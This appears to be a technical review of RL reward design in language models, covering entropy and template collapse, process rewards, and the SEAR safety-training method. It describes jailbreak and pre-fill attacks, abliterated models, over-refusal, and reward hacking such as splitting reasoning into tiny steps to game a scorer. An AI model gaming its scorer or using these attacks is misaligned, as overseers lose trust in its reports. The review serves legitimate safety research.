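The ideal policy and the blanket refuser both have zero entropy on every prompt. Mutual information distinguishes them only because the set includes harmless prompts. On harmful prompts alone, both policies always refuse, so mutual information is zero for both. Low entropy on harmful prompts is therefore desirable, but it cannot show that a model has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

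Mutual information has limits too. It measures whether responses depend on the prompt, not whether they are correct, so a policy that answered every harmful prompt and refused every harmless one would also score 1 bit. A reasoning trace could repeat the user's topic and then follow the same script each time. The repeated topic would identify the prompt even if the script determined the decision. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish dependence on the input from faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning reflects the true basis of a decision. Kim and Kumar checked whether SEAR's reasoning depends on the prompt.

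### Templated reasoning in agents

None of the RAGEN-2 tasks concerns safety. Wang and colleagues trained agents to solve Sokoban box-pushing puzzles, cross a slippery frozen lake, answer mathematics questions, search for information, shop online and write programs. Most experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. The results show how reasoning can become templated under reinforcement learning, but they do not show that safety training has the same effect.

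Mutual information is impractical to compute exactly for long texts, so they estimated it by matching reasoning to prompts. For every trace in a batch, they calculated the probability that the model would produce it after its own prompt and after each of the others. One score is the share of traces for which the true prompt gives the highest probability. With eight prompts, guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Other scores take the trace's log-probability under its own prompt and subtract its average log-probability under the mixture of all prompts. The calculation reuses the training rollouts and needs no separate judge.

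In ordinary training runs, the matching score fell early, before the success rate did, while the entropy of the reasoning stayed high. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. Reasoning also became shorter in all eight environments where they examined its length. They regard this as a sign of templates, although a model that has learned a task may also need fewer words.

They then compared runs with different strengths of entropy bonus, KL penalty and filtering (the remedy described below). The best mutual-information score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the success rate, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. Mutual information was the better indicator, but it accounted for only about 15% of the variation in ranks. Some of the correlation may also come from the filtering, which tended to raise both mutual information and the success rate.

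Some runs departed far from the trend. In one set of Sokoban experiments, the setting with the highest success rate, 45%, had a matching score of 0.36, lower than the unfiltered run's 0.54. The setting with the highest matching score, 0.91, had a success rate of only 16%, so reasoning that identifies the puzzle is evidently not enough to solve it.

### Weak reward signals and filtering

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to a low signal-to-noise ratio in the updates. One part of each update comes from differences in reward between rollouts for the same prompt. The size of this part is at most

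C × √Var(R|X),

where Var(R|X) is the variance of the reward for that prompt and C depends on the policy. If the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.01, the upper limit falls to a fifth. The other part comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which do not depend on the reward. When most prompts have little reward variance, these two terms dominate, and the entropy bonus can keep the wording varied while the reasoning loses its connection to the prompt. Chen and colleagues' theorem about harmful prompts covers the extreme case, in which the reward part is zero.

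Measurements of the updates fit this account. When Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by reward variance, the part of the update driven by reward grew with the variance, while the part from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed about the same. They also trained separate Sokoban models on each quarter of the prompts. Training on the quarter with the highest variance produced a success rate of 21.1% and a mutual-information score of 0.95, compared with 11.0% and 0.73 for the quarter with the lowest. The third quarter produced a success rate of 10.7%, so success did not fall at every step.

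The evidence that the KL penalty and entropy bonus erase the differences between prompts is weaker. The KL penalty pulls the policy towards a reference model whose reasoning depends on the prompt, so a strong penalty should help preserve that dependence. An appendix to the paper describes runs with entropy or KL regularisation that kept their mutual information while the ordinary run lost it. Random differences in reward could also cause this loss, since GRPO magnifies them when a prompt's rewards are almost uniform.

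The proposed remedy leaves out prompts with little reward variance. At each step, the algorithm ranks the prompts from highest to lowest variance and keeps the fewest top prompts that together account for a chosen share of the total, usually 90%. Suppose eight prompts have variances of 4, 3, 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 10. The first three add up to 9, so the algorithm keeps only those. If the variances were nearly equal, it would keep almost all of the prompts.

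With PPO on Qwen2.5-3B, filtering raised the average success rate on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%, with the largest gain, 16 points, on Sokoban. With GRPO, the average rose from 67.5% to 71.2%, although success on the frozen-lake task fell by 3 points. Other Sokoban experiments with the same model and a 90% threshold gave gains of about 3 to 20 points. Filtering also cut the time per training step by 26 to 41%, because fewer rollouts entered the update.

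Another version kept every prompt but used only the eight best and eight worst rollouts for each. Success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, compared with 23.6% for filtering by prompt. But the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20, while filtering by prompt raised it to 1.80. Performance can therefore improve somewhat even as the reasoning becomes less specific to the prompt.

In safety training, the same filter would drop harmful prompts that the policy always refuses. This would stop further updates where a stock refusal already earns the maximum reward, but it would not replace that refusal with anything better. Like other filters, it would also drop the harmful prompts that the policy always answers, where change is most needed. The filter also depends on reward variance reflecting real differences in quality. On the frozen-lake task, its advantage disappeared when 80% or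 more of the movement was random. An inconsistent safety judge could have a similar effect by giving equally good answers different scores, which would make a prompt look informative when it isn't.

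## Step-by-step rewards and entropy in data-analysis agents

Scores for the reasoning can separate rollouts whose answers score the same. The most direct evidence on whether they also preserve entropy comes from data-analysis agents. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one such agent with outcome rewards and another with outcome rewards plus scores for its steps, and recorded entropy during both runs.

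### How DataPRM scores a step

A data-analysis agent answers questions about files in steps. In each step it reasons briefly, writes code and reads the output. A process reward model is trained to rate these steps. Qiu and colleagues first tried three existing ones and found two faults. The models missed silent errors, in which code runs normally but gives a wrong result. For example, an agent reported drawing a 5.5 km risk zone on a map, but the zone was missing from the image. The models also gave very low scores to recoverable mistakes, such as guessing a column name that does not exist, even though the error message helps the agent learn what the file contains.

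Their replacement, DataPRM, has 4 billion parameters and can run its own code to check a step. It gives 1 to a sound step, 0 to a fatal mistake, and 0.5 to a mistake the agent can correct from the feedback. To produce training data, Qiu and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, attempt each task four times and kept only the tasks on which its final answers disagreed. Another large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the steps using error categories that human experts had checked. In 100 spot checks, its scores were right 86% of the time. DataPRM learned from more than 7,000 of these examples by supervised fine-tuning.

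For reinforcement learning, the reward for a rollout of T steps is

r = (1 − β) × r_outcome + β × (r₁ + … + r_T)/T,

where r₁ to r_T are DataPRM's scores and β is 0.5. If the last step's score disagrees with the outcome, the outcome replaces it. GRPO then compares four rollouts per task and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Qiu and colleagues call this process supervision, but it is a dense outcome reward, because the step scores end up in a single number.

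Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task, each with four steps, and all four give wrong answers. The first mistake comes at the fourth, third, second and first step respectively. If each step before the mistake scores 1 and every step from the mistake onwards scores 0, the average step scores are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. An outcome reward would give all four attempts an advantage of zero, while the combined reward gives them +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training therefore makes the first attempt more probable, including its mistaken fourth step, because that step also receives +1.34.

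### Entropy with and without the step scores

The agent in both runs was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter coding model. With outcome rewards alone, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 steps and the reward stopped rising. With the step scores, entropy stayed at about 0.18 and the reward kept rising.

The agent trained with step scores answered 78.73% of questions correctly on DABench, a data-analysis benchmark, and 64.84% on TableBench, a benchmark of questions about tables. It scored higher on both than the outcome-only agent and a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues call the gains over outcome rewards substantial, but they plot the baselines without stating the margins. Pass@3, the share of questions that at least one of three attempts answers correctly, rose with step scores but not with outcome rewards alone. Qiu and colleagues attribute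 this to the higher entropy.

The gap in entropy is modest, since 0.12 corresponds to 1.13 effective options per token and 0.18 to 1.20. The "collapsed" data-analysis agent also kept several times as much entropy as ordinary GRPO in the mathematics runs of Jin and colleagues, which ended at 0.018, although different models and tasks make the levels hard to compare. Qiu and colleagues report no repeated runs. They list one set of training settings, including the wider upper clipping bound, and presumably used it for both rewards, but they do not say so. The two reward curves may also measure different things. If the curve for the second run plots the combined reward, it could rise because the steps score better, even if the answers do not improve.

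The experiment also doesn't show why entropy stayed higher. Step scores add a training signal when all four attempts fail, as in the example above, but they also add one when all four succeed, which can discourage exploration. For a question that the agent gets right 80% of the time, all four attempts succeed in 41% of groups. Suppose three of them go straight to the answer, while the fourth first guesses a wrong column name and recovers. With step scores of 1, 0.5, 1 and 1, the fourth attempt's reward is 0.94, compared with 1 for the others. GRPO gives it an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had been the only failure in the group. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a score of 0 for the wrong guess would have led to the same advantage, so the more lenient score of 0.5 doesn't protect exploration in this group. An outcome reward would have given all four attempts an advantage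 of zero. Finer rewards therefore have no guaranteed effect on entropy.

### Giving credit for a correct beginning

The argument that process rewards preserve exploration is stronger when they score the tokens before a mistake differently from those after it. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) presents such a method for mathematics, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). A process reward model finds the first incorrect step in each failed solution, and the steps before it form the good prefix. Of 3,000 sampled failed solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and the good prefix made up 34% of the steps on average.

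These beginnings are often worth keeping. A partly trained model failed eight of 30 competition problems in all 32 attempts at each, but solved them when it restarted from a good prefix. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because the model had 32 new attempts from each prefix, possibly about a thousand per problem.

In VPPO, every token of a correct solution scores 1, every token of a rewarded prefix scores 0.5, and all other tokens score 0. The algorithm averages the scores within each solution, takes the mean of these averages over the group, and subtracts that mean from each token's score. Unlike standard GRPO, VPPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

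Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small tree of reasoning steps. One solution goes through steps 1a and 2a to a correct answer. Another goes through 1b and 2b, which are also correct, but contains a mistake at 3b. Continuing from 2b to 3c would have led to the correct answer, but the policy did not sample 3c. The table shows the advantages for this tree, assuming all steps are equally long. The second and third groups contain more copies of the failed solution, and the calculation with outcome rewards omits the division by the standard deviation.

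| Group and reward | Correct solution | Steps 1b and 2b | Step 3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, one failed: outcome | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| One correct, one failed: VPPO | +0.33 | −0.17 | −0.67 |
| One correct, seven failed: outcome | +0.88 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| One correct, seven failed: VPPO | +0.58 | +0.08 | −0.42 |
| Eight failed: outcome | – | 0 | 0 |
| Eight failed: VPPO | – | +0.17 | −0.33 |

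With outcome rewards, 1b and 2b lose probability whenever the group contains a correct solution. With VPPO, they lose less in the first group and gain in the other two. A good prefix gains probability whenever the group's mean is below 0.5, mainly on problems the policy seldom solves. For a more capable, instruction-tuned model, Liu and colleagues raise negative advantages on the prefix to zero, so the prefix's steps never lose probability directly.

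The effect on entropy depends on what the policy does after 2b. Suppose it continues with 3b 80% of the time and 3c 20% of the time. Lowering 3b to 60% raises the entropy of this choice from 0.50 to 0.67 nats. An outcome reward also penalises 3b, but it makes the policy less likely to reach this choice. VPPO keeps the second route available until the policy finds 3c. If the policy then comes to choose 3c most of the time, entropy at that point falls again, as it should.

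A theorem in the same paper explains the benefit for hard problems. In a tree with H steps, two options at each step and one correct path, a random policy finds the full path once in 2^H attempts, or once in 1,024 for ten steps. Training with outcome rewards therefore needs a number of samples that grows roughly as 2^H/H. If good prefixes also earn credit, the number grows roughly in proportion to H, because half of all attempts get the first step right and the policy can learn one step at a time. The theorem assumes a scorer that makes no mistakes. It also covers only the speed of learning, not the final entropy, which is close to zero once a policy has learned the only correct path.

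### Results in mathematics

Liu and colleagues measured coverage but not policy entropy. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, coverage tended to be lower after entropy collapse. Liu and colleagues also tested a reward that, like that of Qiu and colleagues, averages the step scores and adds the outcome, but weights the step scores at 0.8 instead of 0.5. In the table, accuracy is the average over eight mathematics benchmarks, and coverage is the share of AIME competition problems solved at least once in 128 attempts.

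| Model and measure | GRPO | Averaged step scores | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy (%) | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, coverage (%) | 49.9 | 46.5 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy (%) | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, coverage (%) | 53.3 | 53.6 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, accuracy (%) | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, coverage (%) | 68.1 | 65.3 | 70.6 |

VPPO improved both measures on all three models. Some of the accuracy gain comes from omitting the standard deviation, since GRPO without it averaged 34.0%, 37.0% and 43.3%. Averaged step scores gave lower accuracy than GRPO on every model and improved coverage only slightly on one. The data-analysis agent's success may therefore depend more on DataPRM checking its judgements by running code, or on the lower weight of the step scores, than on adding step scores to the reward in general.

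### Higher entropy without better answers

A reward can keep reasoning long and varied without making it more useful. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the longest selection of numbers that rises in the list's original order. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606, which has a length of three. One reward checked only the subsequence's length. Under this reward, the policy stopped reasoning and gave terse answers after a few updates, and entropy dropped sharply. A second reward gave 90% of the credit for the correct length and 10% for the required format, which included a reasoning trace. Entropy stayed higher, and responses remained about as long as the original model's.

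Even so, the two policies ended with similar accuracy on both the length and the exact subsequence. With the format reward, nearly all responses contained Python code, compared with 35% before training, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer. Simple features of the list, such as its longest unbroken rise, predicted 74% of the variance in the answers of the policy trained without the format reward and 87% with it. Alam and Rastogi take this as a sign that both policies relied on shortcuts. However, some of these features approximate the correct length, so they would also predict the answers of a policy that solved the task properly.

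The format reward only checks that a trace is present, so the result provides little evidence about rewards for good reasoning. The runs also had different length limits, 7,680 tokens with the format reward and 2,048 without it, which may explain some of the difference in length. The result is still a reason not to treat entropy or length as a measure of reasoning.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, rewarded the content of the reasoning trace. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. Gemini-3.1-Pro listens to each recording and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the reasoning, such as whether it relies on sounds that are in the recording. During training, Gemini compares eight rollouts, adds harder criteria, and drops any that all eight meet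 or all eight miss. The reward combines the rubric score, the correctness and format of the answer, and a penalty for long traces.

Yu and colleagues report that the length of the reasoning stabilised without shrinking to almost nothing. The rubric encourages longer traces, because they can meet more criteria, and the penalty encourages shorter ones, so the stable length depends on how the researchers balanced the two. This stability is evidence against a collapse in length, but it doesn't show that the policy kept its entropy. The rubric score is also part of a single number for the whole rollout.

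### When the policy learns to please the scorer

A process reward can itself narrow a policy's behaviour if the scorer gives higher scores to a style of reasoning that is already common. A scorer that penalises every failed guess, as the existing models did in data analysis, would push an agent towards steps that seem unlikely to fail and away from steps that would reveal more about the file.

The policy can also exploit how the scorer divides the text. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the entire good prefix, their model learned to split its reasoning into many tiny steps, so that more text came before the first mistake. In one example, it used 26 numbered steps for a problem that another version solved in four. Leaving the end of the prefix unrewarded greatly reduced the number of steps and raised average accuracy from 34.4% to 35.4%.

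Rewarding an intermediate step can lead a model to do that step instead of the task, even when the step can be checked perfectly. In a second task, Alam and Rastogi asked the model to choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a timetable. A standard method starts by sorting the activities by finishing time, so they rewarded only correct sorting. Accuracy fell to nearly zero because the model gave the sorted list as its final answer. They then switched to rewarding the correct number of activities. The model recovered if it had spent 10 updates on sorting, but after 30 it failed to improve even on the training problems. Rewarding the answer, the selected activities and the sorting together avoided the collapse but did not improve sorting on new problems.

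### What carries over to safety training

Advantages are calculated the same way in any subject. Suppose all eight rollouts for a harmful prompt end in a harmful answer, but in three of them the model correctly identifies the danger in its trace. An outcome reward gives no signal because all eight rollouts receive the same reward, while a separate score for the trace can make that recognition more likely. A score averaged over the whole rollout would also reinforce the harmful answer, just as the averaged DataPRM scores reinforce a mistaken last step.

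The methods for checking step scores are harder to apply to safety training. DataPRM can run code to test a step, and its training reward still includes a verified answer. Liu and colleagues chose their scorer's threshold using mathematics solutions in which the first mistake had already been located. At that threshold, the scorer found the exact step 63% of the time and placed the mistake too late in only 7% of cases, so they seldom rewarded a wrong step. Safety reasoning has no comparable reference. If a trace considers how someone might misuse a chemical and then explains how to store it safely, one judge may call the first part a useful check and another may call it harmful. Researchers can measure how often judges agree, but agreement does not show that a step was right.

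The tree also represents harmful prompts poorly, because it has one correct path that is hard to find, whereas a harmful prompt has many safe answers, including a stock refusal. Credit for partial progress helps when the policy almost never reaches a safe answer. When the policy already refuses every time, the value of a process reward depends on whether the judge can distinguish reasoning about the particular request from recited general cautions. If it can't, it would reward the recited cautions, and the policy could learn a template for its reasoning as well as for its refusals. The SEAR experiments directly test scoring reasoning and answers separately in safety training.

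## Separate rewards for reasoning and answer: the SEAR experiments

Kim and Kumar built SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning) to reduce over-refusal. With TARS, Kim and colleagues had already improved the balance between safety and refusals by training a model to reason before answering. Kim and Kumar argue that this reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a response the model would have given anyway. SEAR rewards the model for thinking through the dangerous side of a harmful request in its reasoning trace and then giving a safe answer. Other safety methods that score the trace usually penalise such thoughts.

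### How open models reason about harmful requests

Kim and Kumar gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset in which many requests are disguised by role play or some other pretext. They sorted the reasoning traces into five bands by harmfulness and checked how safe the answers in each band were. The models rarely considered a harmful reading of the request, and when they did, their answers became less safe.

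Two sample responses illustrate this. One prompt casts the model as an airport adviser and asks how to get a package through the airport hidden in someone's luggage. Qwen3-4B identifies possible smuggling in the first sentence of its trace and spends the rest on the law and legitimate courier services. Another prompt asks how to cheat a self-checkout till. Qwen3-1.7B goes over possible tricks at length and then recommends one. Neither model flips back, Kim and Kumar's term for examining the danger and then returning to a safe answer.

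All 1,000 prompts were harmful, so this evidence does not cover how the models reason about harmless prompts, where over-refusal happens. A model that recognises an obvious smuggling request may also have no need to explore it. The answers became less safe as the traces became more harmful, which one would not expect if the traces were pure rubber stamps. But this could happen without the trace influencing the answer, since a model that fails to recognise a harmful request may write both a harmful trace and a harmful answer.

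The pattern also makes it risky to encourage harmful reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, write the probability of an answer as a sum over the traces that could precede it:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | trace, prompt) × P(trace | prompt).

Suppose a model writes a harmful trace for 10% of harmful prompts. It gives a harmful answer after 60% of those traces and after 2% of the others, so 7.8% of its answers are harmful. If training raised the share of harmful traces to 60% and changed nothing else, 36.8% of answers would be harmful. To bring that share back to 7.8%, training would also have to make harmful answers follow only about 12% of harmful traces, down from 60%.

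### The rewards in SEAR

Kim and Kumar describe the training as a game between two players. The reasoning player looks for ways to produce an unsafe response, and the answer player keeps the final output safe. A single model plays both roles in different parts of the same rollout. Training starts from the 1.5-billion-parameter supervised model in the TARS recipe.

On harmful prompts, OpenAI's Moderation API supplies two scores. The reasoning reward, r_h, rises with the harmfulness of the trace up to a cap of 0.3 and stays constant beyond it. The answer reward, r_s, rises with the safety of the answer.

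On harmless prompts, the reward r_i is the average of two scores for the answer. Skywork, an open reward model, rates how helpful the answer is, and GPT-5-mini checks whether it is a refusal.

In the final design, the reward for each token depends on the prompt and the token's position:

| Prompt | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | r_h | r_s |
| Harmless | r_i | r_i |

SEAR uses process rewards only on harmful prompts and an ordinary outcome reward on harmless ones. If process rewards reduce over-refusal, the effect must carry over from harmful prompts to harmless ones.

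Half of the training prompts were harmful. A tenth of the harmless ones were ambiguous prompts from OR-Bench, which made up about 5% of the total. In TARS, ambiguous prompts made up 25% when half of the prompts were harmful, and leaving them out led to more refusals. The 5% share may have made over-refusal harder to correct in all of Kim and Kumar's runs.

### Adding the two scores together

Kim and Kumar first tried a dense outcome reward, the sum of r_h and r_s. The table below shows three invented rollouts for one harmful prompt. Rollout A explores the harmful reading and then answers safely, as Kim and Kumar intend. B reasons cautiously and answers safely, while C explores the harmful reading and gives a largely harmful answer. Each advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

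| Rollout | Reasoning score | Answer score | Advantage from the sum, all tokens | Separate advantage, reasoning | Separate advantage, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1.0 | +0.37 | +0.10 | +0.27 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | +0.07 | −0.20 | +0.27 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.43 | +0.10 | −0.53 |

The sum correctly ranks A first. However, A gains probability while C loses it, even though their traces are equally harmful. So whether harmful reasoning becomes more common depends on how often a safe answer follows it.

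In the dense outcome run, answer safety soon approached its maximum because it was easier to optimise than harmful reasoning. The reasoning then kept getting more harmful. In a group where every answer scores 1.0, the summed rewards differ only in the reasoning score. If the group consisted of just A and B, dividing by the standard deviation would give every token in A an advantage of +1 and every token in B an advantage of −1. The update would penalise B's safe answer because the reasoning before it was cautious.

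Kim and Kumar report that this imbalance made over-refusal worse. They attribute this to harmful and harmless prompts sharing one "KL budget", so that a large change on one kind of prompt has side effects on the other. "Budget" is a loose description, because GRPO applies the KL penalty to each token and sets no shared limit across prompts. The side effects could also occur because updates for harmful prompts change weights that the model uses for harmless ones.

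### Leaving out the safe answers

In the second design, Kim and Kumar kept the summed reward but left out every rollout whose answer already had the maximum safety score, to slow the training of the answers to the pace of the reasoning. The reasoning now became less harmful during training, although the reward was meant to make it more harmful.

Of the three rollouts, for example, the filter removes A and B because both have perfect answers. Only C remains, and all its tokens, including those in the harmful trace, have an advantage of −0.43. This leaves no training example in which harmful reasoning came before a safe answer.

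The summed reward still contains a term for harmful reasoning. If the group also had a rollout with a cautious trace and a harmful answer, that rollout would have a lower sum than C and lose more. Such rollouts are uncommon because harmful answers in the starting models tend to follow harmful traces. Kim and Kumar attribute the run's eventual optimisation of answer safety alone to this correlation.

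### Giving each part its own advantage

The third design is SEAR, which gives the reasoning and the answer separate advantages. In the example, the traces of A and C become more likely and B's becomes less likely, while the answers of A and B become more likely and C's becomes less likely. During training, the reasoning became more harmful, but not uncontrollably so, and the answers stayed safe.

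C's trace gains even though a harmful answer followed it. SEAR relies on the answer tokens to correct this. As harmful traces become more common, the policy produces more of its answers after such traces, and r_s rewards the answers that are still safe, so the model learns to switch back to safe behaviour after harmful reasoning.

When the rewards are summed, the cap of 0.3 makes the reasoning count for less than the answer, whose score can vary by up to 1. This design computes the advantages separately, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference in scale. The reasoning advantages become +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71, and the answer advantages become +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. The cap then limits how harmful a trace has to be to earn the full reward, but it does not weaken the push towards harmful reasoning.

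Kim and Kumar also changed the filter so that SEAR updates the policy only on rollouts whose answer advantage is not zero, which keeps A, B and C in the batch. When every answer in a group scores the same, the whole group drops out, so its reasoning doesn't affect the update. Harmful reasoning therefore stops gaining probability on prompts whose answers have all become safe, which is where the dense outcome run went wrong.

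This filter makes it harder to say what stabilised the training, because the third run differs from the second both in how it assigns rewards to tokens and in which rollouts it leaves out. A run with the summed reward and the third run's filter would keep A, B and C in the batch, so the second run's problem would not arise in this group. It would also drop groups with uniformly safe answers, so harmful reasoning could not keep growing there. That combination might have been stable too, although A's and C's identical traces would still receive opposite advantages.

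The filter also removes the training signal that reasoning scores could provide in groups whose answers all score the same, so SEAR does not solve the problem of uniform groups.

### Ways to separate the rewards less completely

The process-supervised variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* gives each token credit for its own step and all later steps. If the trace and the answer counted as two steps, the reasoning tokens would receive the sum of the two normalised advantages, which is +1.41 for A and −0.71 for both B and C. This would reward harmful exploration when a safe answer followed it and penalise it when a harmful answer did.

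This rule rewards the combination that Kim and Kumar want, but it pushes towards harmful reasoning less strongly than SEAR does. If ρ is the correlation between the harmfulness of the trace and that of the answer within a group, the average push is 1 − ρ times its size under SEAR. In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the push is half as strong. If ρ were 0.9, it would be a tenth as strong. The training signal therefore weakens as the habit it is meant to break gets stronger. Complete separation avoids this because the reasoning reward does not depend on the answer.

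Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, keep one advantage per rollout but normalise each reward before adding them. They show that GRPO loses information by adding the rewards before normalising. With two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, if one rollout earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it twice as much advantage for earning both as for earning one.

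They tested competing rewards by training models to solve mathematics problems correctly and keep their responses short. With GRPO, the correctness reward began to decline after about 400 steps, while with GDPO it kept improving. One 1.5-billion-parameter model reached up to 6.3% higher accuracy on AIME problems with GDPO than with GRPO. Better normalisation can therefore stabilise some competing rewards without giving different tokens different advantages. Kim and Kumar did not include this design in their comparison.

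GDPO may suit SEAR's two rewards less well. It gives A, B and C advantages in the proportions +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and applies them to the answers as well as the traces, so it would discourage B's safe answer as strongly as C's harmful one. GDPO allows a lower weight on the reasoning reward, which would reduce this problem.

Two rewards that are exact opposites still cancel under GDPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO preserves a signal for three rollouts that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another, but each rollout's two normalised scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they sum to zero. Separate advantages for separate tokens would keep the signal if the two rewards judged different parts of the text.

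The same paper recommends making one reward conditional on another when one of them matters more. If SEAR did this, a trace would earn credit for harmful exploration only if the answer was safe. The reasoning scores of A, B and C would then be 0.3, 0 and 0, and only A's trace would gain probability. This would reward flipping back directly, while SEAR rewards harmful exploration and the safe answer separately and relies on training to combine them.

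### Safety and compliance after training

Kim and Kumar measured safety as the average defence success rate on HarmBench under two attacks, PAIR and GCG. They aimed the GCG attack at the beginning of the reasoning. Compliance is the average share of responses that did not refuse on three sets of harmless prompts that look harmful: XSTest, FalseReject and part of Fortress, a benchmark about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They combined safety s and compliance c in a quadratic mean:

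score = √((s² + c²)/2).

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR-1.5B | 0.930 |
| Dense outcome reward | 0.910 |
| TARS 7B | 0.909 |
| Outcome reward | 0.892 |

SEAR scored highest, although TARS 7B has more than four times as many parameters. The outcome and dense outcome models used the same starting model, prompts and reward models as SEAR, so they are the fairest comparison. Adding a score for the harmful reasoning to the answer's score accounts for 0.018 of SEAR's lead over the outcome reward. Switching to separate advantages, along with the new filter, adds another 0.020.

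The dense outcome model did better than the outcome model despite the problem Kim and Kumar saw in its training curves, so rewarding exploration evidently still helped.

A quadratic mean is an odd measure of balance because, for the same average, it gives uneven results a higher score. A model that refused everything, with perfect safety and no compliance, would score 0.71, slightly more than a model with 0.70 on both. A score of 0.930 could come from 0.93 on both measures or from 0.99 on one and 0.87 on the other. Kim and Kumar plot safety and compliance separately, and SEAR lies on the outer edge of that plot, but they print only the combined score. Readers therefore cannot tell from the printed figures how much of the gain comes from reduced over-refusal.

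The final SEAR model averages the weights of models from four training runs. Kim and Kumar did this because training with competing goals can oscillate, as it does in other two-player games, and they warn that checkpoints differ both within a run and between runs. They did the same for the outcome and dense outcome models, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But they did not measure how much the result would change if they repeated all four runs, and a difference of 0.02 could be smaller than that variation. Anyone who trained a single SEAR model might also get a worse result.

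Kim and Kumar also tested whether a model could learn from examples to flip back to safe reasoning. They used an "abliterated" version of Qwen3-4B, whose refusals had been disabled, to write harmful openings for the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash then continued each opening towards a safe conclusion and wrote the answer. They fine-tuned SEAR's starting model on these responses, using the same prompts as SEAR, and chose the learning rate with the lowest validation loss.

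The supervised model did worse than SEAR, especially against jailbreaks, so imitating the pattern was less effective than practising it with feedback. The paper contradicts itself about the supervised model, calling it compliant but also saying that it over-refuses. The training texts also differed, with the supervised model imitating harmful openings written by another model and SEAR learning from its own traces.

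SEAR had a higher average score than the outcome and dense outcome models on five general benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and reading. Its extra training on harmful reasoning therefore did not reduce general ability relative to those two methods.

### Forcing the reasoning to start badly

On the 1,000 WildJailbreak prompts, SEAR produced harmful traces more often than other safety-trained models did, and its answers after harmful traces were safer than theirs. The first result is expected because SEAR's reward encouraged harmful traces. The second comparison is uneven because the models produce these traces for different reasons. An ordinary safety-trained model writes a harmful trace mostly when it has failed to detect the danger, while SEAR writes one because training encouraged it, often on prompts whose danger it may detect.

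A pre-fill attack removes much of this difference, because the researcher chooses how the reasoning starts. Kim and Kumar had the abliterated model write several harmful opening sentences, replaced the tested model's own opening with them, and let the tested model continue. They used harmful prompts from Fortress and from ClearHarm, a set of requests with unmistakably harmful intent. The table gives the average safety of the answers, as rated by the Moderation API.

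| Model | ClearHarm | Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| SEAR-1.5B | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Dense outcome reward | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Outcome reward | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.610 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.776 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.809 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.752 | 0.659 |

The model trained with a plain outcome reward already resisted the attack far better than any of the Qwen3 models, even the one with 32 billion parameters, so most of the gap between SEAR and the Qwen3 models does not depend on rewarding harmful reasoning or on separate advantages. Model size alone did not help much. SEAR beat the dense outcome model by only 0.007 on ClearHarm and 0.017 on Fortress, which is too little to be sure of without repeated experiments. It beat the plain outcome model by more, 0.032 on ClearHarm and 0.046 on Fortress.

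The Moderation API also supplied the safety reward in training, so all three reinforcement-learning models had a chance to adapt to its particular judgements, unlike the Qwen3 models. This could inflate the gap between the two groups. It is less of a concern when comparing SEAR with the outcome and dense outcome models.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Kim and Kumar checked whether SEAR had merely learned to write generic harmful text before its answers. They showed Gemini 2.5 Flash a trace and ten prompts, and asked it to pick the prompt the trace came from. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. They report that Gemini could always identify the correct prompt.

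They also had Gemini rate, from 0 to 1, how deeply each trace explored the prompt's subject. A score of 0.5 means partial exploration and 0.75 means substantive exploration.

| Prompts | SEAR-1.5B | TARS | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (harmful) | 0.866 | 0.832 | 0.865 |
| UltraFeedback (ordinary) | 0.762 | 0.767 | 0.698 |
| Fortress (ambiguous) | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.820 |

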